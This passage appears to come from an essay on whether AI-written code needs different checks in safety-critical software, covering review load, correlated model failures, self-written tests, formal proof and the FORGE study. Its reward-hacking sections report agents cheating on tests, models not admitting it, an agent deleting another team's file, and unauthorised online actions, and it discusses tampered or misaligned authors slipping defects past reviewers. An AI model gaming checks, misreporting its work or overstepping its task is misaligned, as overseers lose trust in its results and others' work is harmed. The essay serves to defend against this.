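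Some code is merged without any review, and in the August data these merges had increased by 76.3%. If that figure refers to their number rather than their share, and total requests nearly doubled, the share that skipped review fell slightly, but there would still be more unread code in use.

Reviewers also need to understand the code they read. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, 52 developers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand. Most participants were junior, and the quiz tested learning rather than the ability to find defects, but the result suggests that developers may understand a model's code less well than code they wrote themselves.

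*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey that shows the same problem. Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, who estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached users before their teams fully understood it. The survey's headline result, that 81% had an AI-linked incident within six months, is less informative, because a large company that uses AI for thousands of changes will probably have at least one such incident even if AI-written code is unusually good.

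### Do controls still matter more than authorship?

Most of these numbers are consistent with the view that checks matter more than authorship. In the expected-harm model, catching 97% of defects instead of 90% cuts escaped defects by a factor of more than three, which is a larger effect than even CodeRabbit's unadjusted ratio of 1.7. DORA similarly found that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses.

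Faros disputes that strong practices protect a team. In its data, organisations that had mature practices before they adopted AI deteriorated just as much as the others. However, an equal percentage increase in failures would leave the ratio between their failure rates unchanged. If failures rose by half everywhere, a careful firm's failure rate might go from 1% of changes to 1.5% and a careless firm's from 10% to 15%, which would still be ten times as high.

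The volume of code is a more serious objection because it weakens the controls. A reviewer with six seconds per line can't check code as thoroughly as one with 18 seconds, even if the company's rules haven't changed. Confidence in AI may make this worse. In a survey of 200 technology leaders by the monitoring company New Relic, cited by Faros, 94% rated AI-written code as better than human code at the point of review, and 62% of teams often released AI-written code without checking it line by line.

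The evidence therefore supports the claim about controls only for organisations that expand their checking as output grows. Spotify tried to do this after its monthly merged changes more than doubled, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how it changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. AI authorship raises the risk for firms that leave their checks unchanged, even if each line is as good as before.

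Faros considers stricter review the wrong response and wants code to be better before review starts, for example by requiring agents to make small changes that pass tests. That would help, but the code would still need review. Faros recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes systems, while an AI tool might review less important code.

Majors argues that engineering needs more discipline when code is easy to produce. People used to learn how software worked mainly by writing it, and they now get much less of that practice. Majors does not propose abandoning code review, but doubts that human minds are a good place to store this knowledge, because people forget, overlook small details and get used to repetition. Majors also thinks engineers have relied too much on reading code and too little on observing how the running system behaves. Honeycomb sells tools for observing running systems,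 but the argument is sound for a web service, where engineers can learn from a small failure and repair it within minutes.

### Where the assurance level requires review

An aircraft manufacturer can't rely on learning from failures in service. At Levels A to C, the developer has to finish the required checks on source code before approval. If the eight engineers wrote such software at triple their old rate but still reviewed 200 lines an hour for 32 hours a week, the review backlog would grow by 12,800 lines a week. The backlog would delay the aircraft, but the extra code would not go into service unchecked.

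Output is also less likely to triple, because every line of code has to trace to a requirement, and writing code faster doesn't increase the number of functions an aircraft needs. Most of the work is in requirements, reviews and tests, so faster coding saves a smaller share of the total.

DO-178C specifies what reviewers must check, but not how long they must spend on each line. A reviewer under pressure to clear the queue could skim 600 lines an hour and sign the same checklist as a careful one. A certification authority could detect this by asking how many lines each review covered and how many hours it took. At Level D, there might be no reviews to report, because the standard doesn't require source code checks at that level.

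## Independent checks on AI-written code

Controls make authorship irrelevant only if they catch the same share of defects whoever or whatever wrote the code. If the catch rate fell because reviewers were rushed, giving them more time can restore it. More time helps much less if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the author, if the author has learned to satisfy the check instead of the requirement, or if the author is trying to get a defect past the check. All of these problems can arise with human authors, but they can be worse with an AI model because the same model may write the code, the tests and the review.

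### Two checks that miss the same defects

If two checks each miss 10% of defects, it is natural to expect the pair to miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. That is right only if the checks are statistically independent, so that the defects the first check missed are no harder than any others for the second. In general:

*Share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses*

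| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both | Escapes per 1,000 defects |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, the same as for other defects | 1% | 10 |
| 30% | 3% | 30 |
| 60% | 6% | 60 |
| 100% | 10% | 100 |

In every row, each check misses 10% of all defects. A company that measured its checks one at a time would therefore get the same results in all four cases, even though ten times as many defects escape in the last as in the first.

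Engineers once hoped to make software extremely reliable by using independently written versions of the same program. In N-version programming, several teams each write a version, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. A related design on the Airbus A310 ran two programs for the slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

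Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and these were generally more obscure than the others. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, a second check similar to the first is most likely to miss the defects that the first one missed.

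The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli added that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability that aircraft need. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. Even showing that they fail together less than once in a billion hours would take billions of hours of testing.

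### Mistakes that AI models share

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents, using 23 models in total, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those also passed a million more. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

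Using a different agent often did not change which inputs caused failures. In 87 of 158 pairs of imperfect programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points are almost in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them.

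Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 of the million inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average would be about 173, so voting improved on a typical program by much less than the drop from 387 to 131 suggests.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs produced 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five came from the same model, it produced only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest number allowed, which programmers are also most likely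 to overlook.

If a second AI check provided the same fraction of its theoretical benefit as voting did, two checks that each miss 10% of defects would together miss roughly 6% with different models and 8% with the same model. They would miss 1% if their misses were independent. The true numbers could be better or worse, because reviewing differs from voting.

More capable models will not necessarily share fewer mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. But in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tasks, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Both studies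 used models that are no longer the best, so it is unclear which pattern applies to current coding agents.

People may share fewer mistakes than models do, at least in some tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts of events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Polling many models can also be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Neither result is about code, but both are reasons not to treat agreement between models as confirmation.

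### One model writing both code and tests

A coding agent often writes a feature and its tests in one session. In the earlier landing-gear horn example, a model that invented a two-second timeout could also write a test that checks for silence after two seconds, and the test would pass.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, used faulty programs from five models to measure whether tests catch fewer faults when a model writes them after the code. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%. Prompting the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference. The study deliberately kept faults that were hard to detect, so both percentages are probably lower than they would be for everyday mistakes.

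Other studies also found that faulty code misleads the model that tests it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote when shown buggy code exposed the bug. The models also wrote many more tests that treated the bug as correct than they did when shown the repaired code. Better information helps only partly. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs that trigger the fault and a description of the intended behaviour, but their tests still caught at most about 30% of faults.

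People don't necessarily write better tests than models do. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that a model's tests caught 69% of 29 real bugs, while human-written tests caught 17%. The comparison favours the model because it received relevant context, whereas the human tests were general-purpose, and because bugs in a project's history have usually got past the tests people had already written. Still, AI-written tests can clearly be useful. The stronger evidence is against letting a model see its own code before it writes the tests.

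### When passing the tests becomes the goal

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. For programming tasks, the score often depends on passing tests. A model usually passes by writing correct code, but any other behaviour that makes the tests pass earns the same score, so training can strengthen that too. Researchers call passing the tests in these other ways reward hacking.

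A passing test is weaker evidence when the author may have written the code specifically to pass it. If an author's programs are right 90% of the time and the tests reject 90% of the wrong ones, about 1.1% of the programs that pass are wrong. If the author finds a way to get half of the wrong programs through, that share rises to 5.3%, even though the tests haven't changed.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

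| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates are only a rough guide to how often a model would game a software test, because they are not specific to coding. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating included interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, told to free up storage space, deleted a file that another team was still using.

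They are still direct evidence that authorship matters. A company that switched from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash but kept the same tests could get much less protection from them. Even a low rate matters at high volume, since 0.8% of 1,000 tasks is eight.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI models cheated in its cybersecurity tests, where it counted any attempt to break the rules or go outside the task as cheating. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates for the five models AISI tested: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating. Asking models whether they had cheated was also unreliable, because they did not always admit it.

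The newer OpenAI models have much lower rates in Gray Swan's tests. Better training may explain this, but the tasks and definitions differ too much for a direct comparison. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, 45 of which an AI classifier labelled as cases of tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they cannot settle the comparison either.

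### Authors who may act in bad faith

Safety standards such as DO-178C mostly assume that programmers are honest but make mistakes. Security practice also plans for a hostile insider, someone with legitimate access who wants to cause harm. A hostile insider can put a defect where the checks are weakest, so a review that catches 97% of honest mistakes might catch very few deliberate ones. Planting sample errors to measure a reviewer's performance, as described earlier for tool qualification, would not reveal this gap unless the samples were hidden as well as the deliberate defects.

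The safety assumption fits ordinary errors by an AI model. The security assumption fits a model that someone has tampered with, for instance by corrupting its training data so that it writes unsafe code in certain situations. It also fits a misaligned model, one whose training gave it goals that its developers did not intend. A software developer usually can't tell from the code which kind of model wrote it, because a defect meant to cause harm can look like a mistake.

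Some evidence suggests that the risk is real. InternetUA reports that, in an Anthropic study from August, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a similar concern about Gray Swan's results. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. However, AISI cautions that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive. None of these findings involves a model sabotaging safety-critical software, but they make it harder to assume that an AI writes code in good faith.

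To limit the damage an insider can do, security teams restrict access, require a second person to approve sensitive changes, and keep records that the person making a change cannot alter. All of these controls can work for an AI author, but the second approval adds little if it comes from the same model. If someone has tampered with the model, the author and the reviewer are in effect the same insider. A tampered model could also write code for thousands of companies at once, whereas a human insider usually works for one.

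### Hidden tests and different checkers

One reply to these objections is to use tests that the model writing the code never sees. The model then cannot copy its mistakes into the tests or write code that satisfies only them. Requirements-based tests can work this way if a tester writes them separately from the code, but the model's developers must also keep them out of its training data. Gray Swan keeps its own test scenarios private for that reason.

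Hidden tests become less useful each time an agent learns whether it passed. If every wrong version had an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, an agent that submitted 20 wrong versions would have an 88% chance of getting at least one through. The team can limit the number of attempts, or keep a second set of tests that it runs only once, just before release.

Another option is to have a different model check the code. The contest-problem results suggest that this is better than using the same model twice but much worse than a fully independent check. Some pairs of models also share more failures than others. On Nogueira and colleagues' measure, where 0 means independence, the least similar pair scored 0.8 and one of the most similar scored 2.4. A company could plant defects in sample code and choose the reviewer that catches the most defects its coding model misses, even if another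 reviewer has a better overall score.

A model from the same company as the one that wrote the code is a poor choice of reviewer. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It often overrated models from its own company even more.

A human checker can know things that no model was told, such as how an altimeter behaves over rough ground. But people and models may struggle with the same parts of a problem, as the students in 1986 and the coding agents in 2026 both did with the interceptor program's geometry. It therefore makes sense to spend people's limited time on requirements and unusual situations, and to use tools for checks that don't need outside knowledge.

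### How a proof can ignore the author

Formal proof can cover every input instead of a chosen sample. An engineer writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and a tool tries to prove that the program satisfies it in all cases. For example, the horn program with misplaced brackets passed four tests with full MC/DC coverage. A verification tool that compared it with the correct rule would find the mistake and report a case where the two differ, such as pressing the test switch while the landing gear is down.

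Proof checking is the best case for the view that the authorship of code need not matter. Finding a proof may take ingenuity, but a checker can verify it mechanically by testing each step against fixed rules of logic and accepting the proof only if every step follows. The author's identity and motives do not affect the result, so a developer can let an untrusted model write both the program and the proof, provided that the checker works correctly and the statement it checks is the right one.

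Aviation rules already accept evidence from formal methods. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use these methods to meet many of the standard's verification objectives, sometimes in place of tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, which means it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers must also justify the assumptions behind each proof. If proofs replace tests, developers must show in another way what structural coverage would have shown, such as the absence of unintended code.

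DO-333 still requires some testing, because a proof about source code doesn't show that the compiler translated the code correctly or that the program works with the aircraft's hardware. The proof tool may also need qualification, like any other checking tool whose results nobody verifies. These requirements apply whether a person or a model wrote the program.

### What FORGE did

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied formal verification to AI-written code with a system called FORGE. It works in four steps:

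1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in the programming language Java from a list of requirements, using only constructs that FORGE can translate.
2. FORGE automatically converts the Java into mathematical models.
3. Three tools check the models. Dafny checks that each operation does what its contract promises. FDR4 looks for deadlocks, in which the controller can do nothing further, and for endless internal loops. Isabelle proves that certain conditions always hold and that every state has a way to continue.
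4. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for the model, which corrects the code and tries again.

The researchers tested it on three robot controllers. For each one, they ran the full process five times and separately made ten attempts without feedback.

| Controller | Requirements | Lines of Java | Full runs that passed every check | Rounds needed | Passed without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
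| Small ground robot | 23 | 221 | 5 of 5 | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| Safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 | 5 of 5 | 2 or 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Chemical-detecting robot | 81 | 618 | 5 of 5 | 2 or 3 | 0 of 10 |

The checks were also fast, taking between about one and 15 minutes per run, not counting the time the model spent writing code. In another 15 runs, Wei and colleagues let the model see compilation and translation errors but withheld the three verifiers' results. All 15 runs ended with code that failed at least one verifier. In six runs only Dafny found the failure, and in two only Isabelle did, so neither tool could replace the other.

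The 0 of 30 result makes the first drafts look more dangerous than they were. All ten versions of the ground robot's code used a name that the verification tools reserve, and all ten versions of the chemical detector's code failed to compile. These failures stop the process but would not necessarily harm anyone. The 15 runs without verifier feedback are better evidence because their code compiled and FORGE could translate it.

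FORGE also showed that a proof, like a test, can become a target. An early version produced some statements that were true of any program, such as a condition that read "true". The verifiers accepted these without proving anything, so the first attempts would have counted as successes. Wei and colleagues replaced the statements and added an automatic search for empty ones. A less obvious weakness, such as a condition that leaves out one dangerous state, would be harder to find automatically.

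The researchers do not present the results as ready for certification. They have not proved that the mathematical models mean the same thing as the Java code, and nobody has qualified the tools. All three controllers are similar in type, and one AI model wrote all the code. FORGE's output is useful evidence for an engineer to examine, but an aviation authority would need considerably more.

### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

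A proof shows that the program matches a formal statement, but it cannot show that the statement describes what people need. Like a passing test, a proof would not reveal that 500 feet is too low for the landing-gear warning, or that Boeing's requirements for MCAS were unsafe.

The danger is greater if the formal statement comes from the code. FORGE generates Dafny contracts from the Java program, so a wrong number in the program can end up in the contract, and the two will match. This is the same mistake as taking a test's expected results from the code under test. FORGE links each requirement to the code that implements it, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this check finds missing implementations, not incorrect ones. A developer can reduce the danger by writing the formal statements from the requirements before any code exists. But if the same model writes both the statements and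 the code, it may misread a requirement the same way twice.

Someone who understands the product therefore has to read the formal statements. This can be quicker than reading the program, but it is still substantial work. The underwater vehicle's controller had one requirement for every 12 lines of Java, and the chemical detector had one for every eight. A reviewer might also find a line of mathematical notation harder to judge than a line of code.

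AI-written code could help reviewers find ambiguous requirements. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the specification was unclear about how to compare certain angles, and some programs failed because they compared them differently from the reference program. A developer could have several models implement a requirement before anyone approves it, then ask an engineer to settle each case where the programs' results differ. This would not reveal that a specified warning height of 500 feet is too low, because every program would use the same height.
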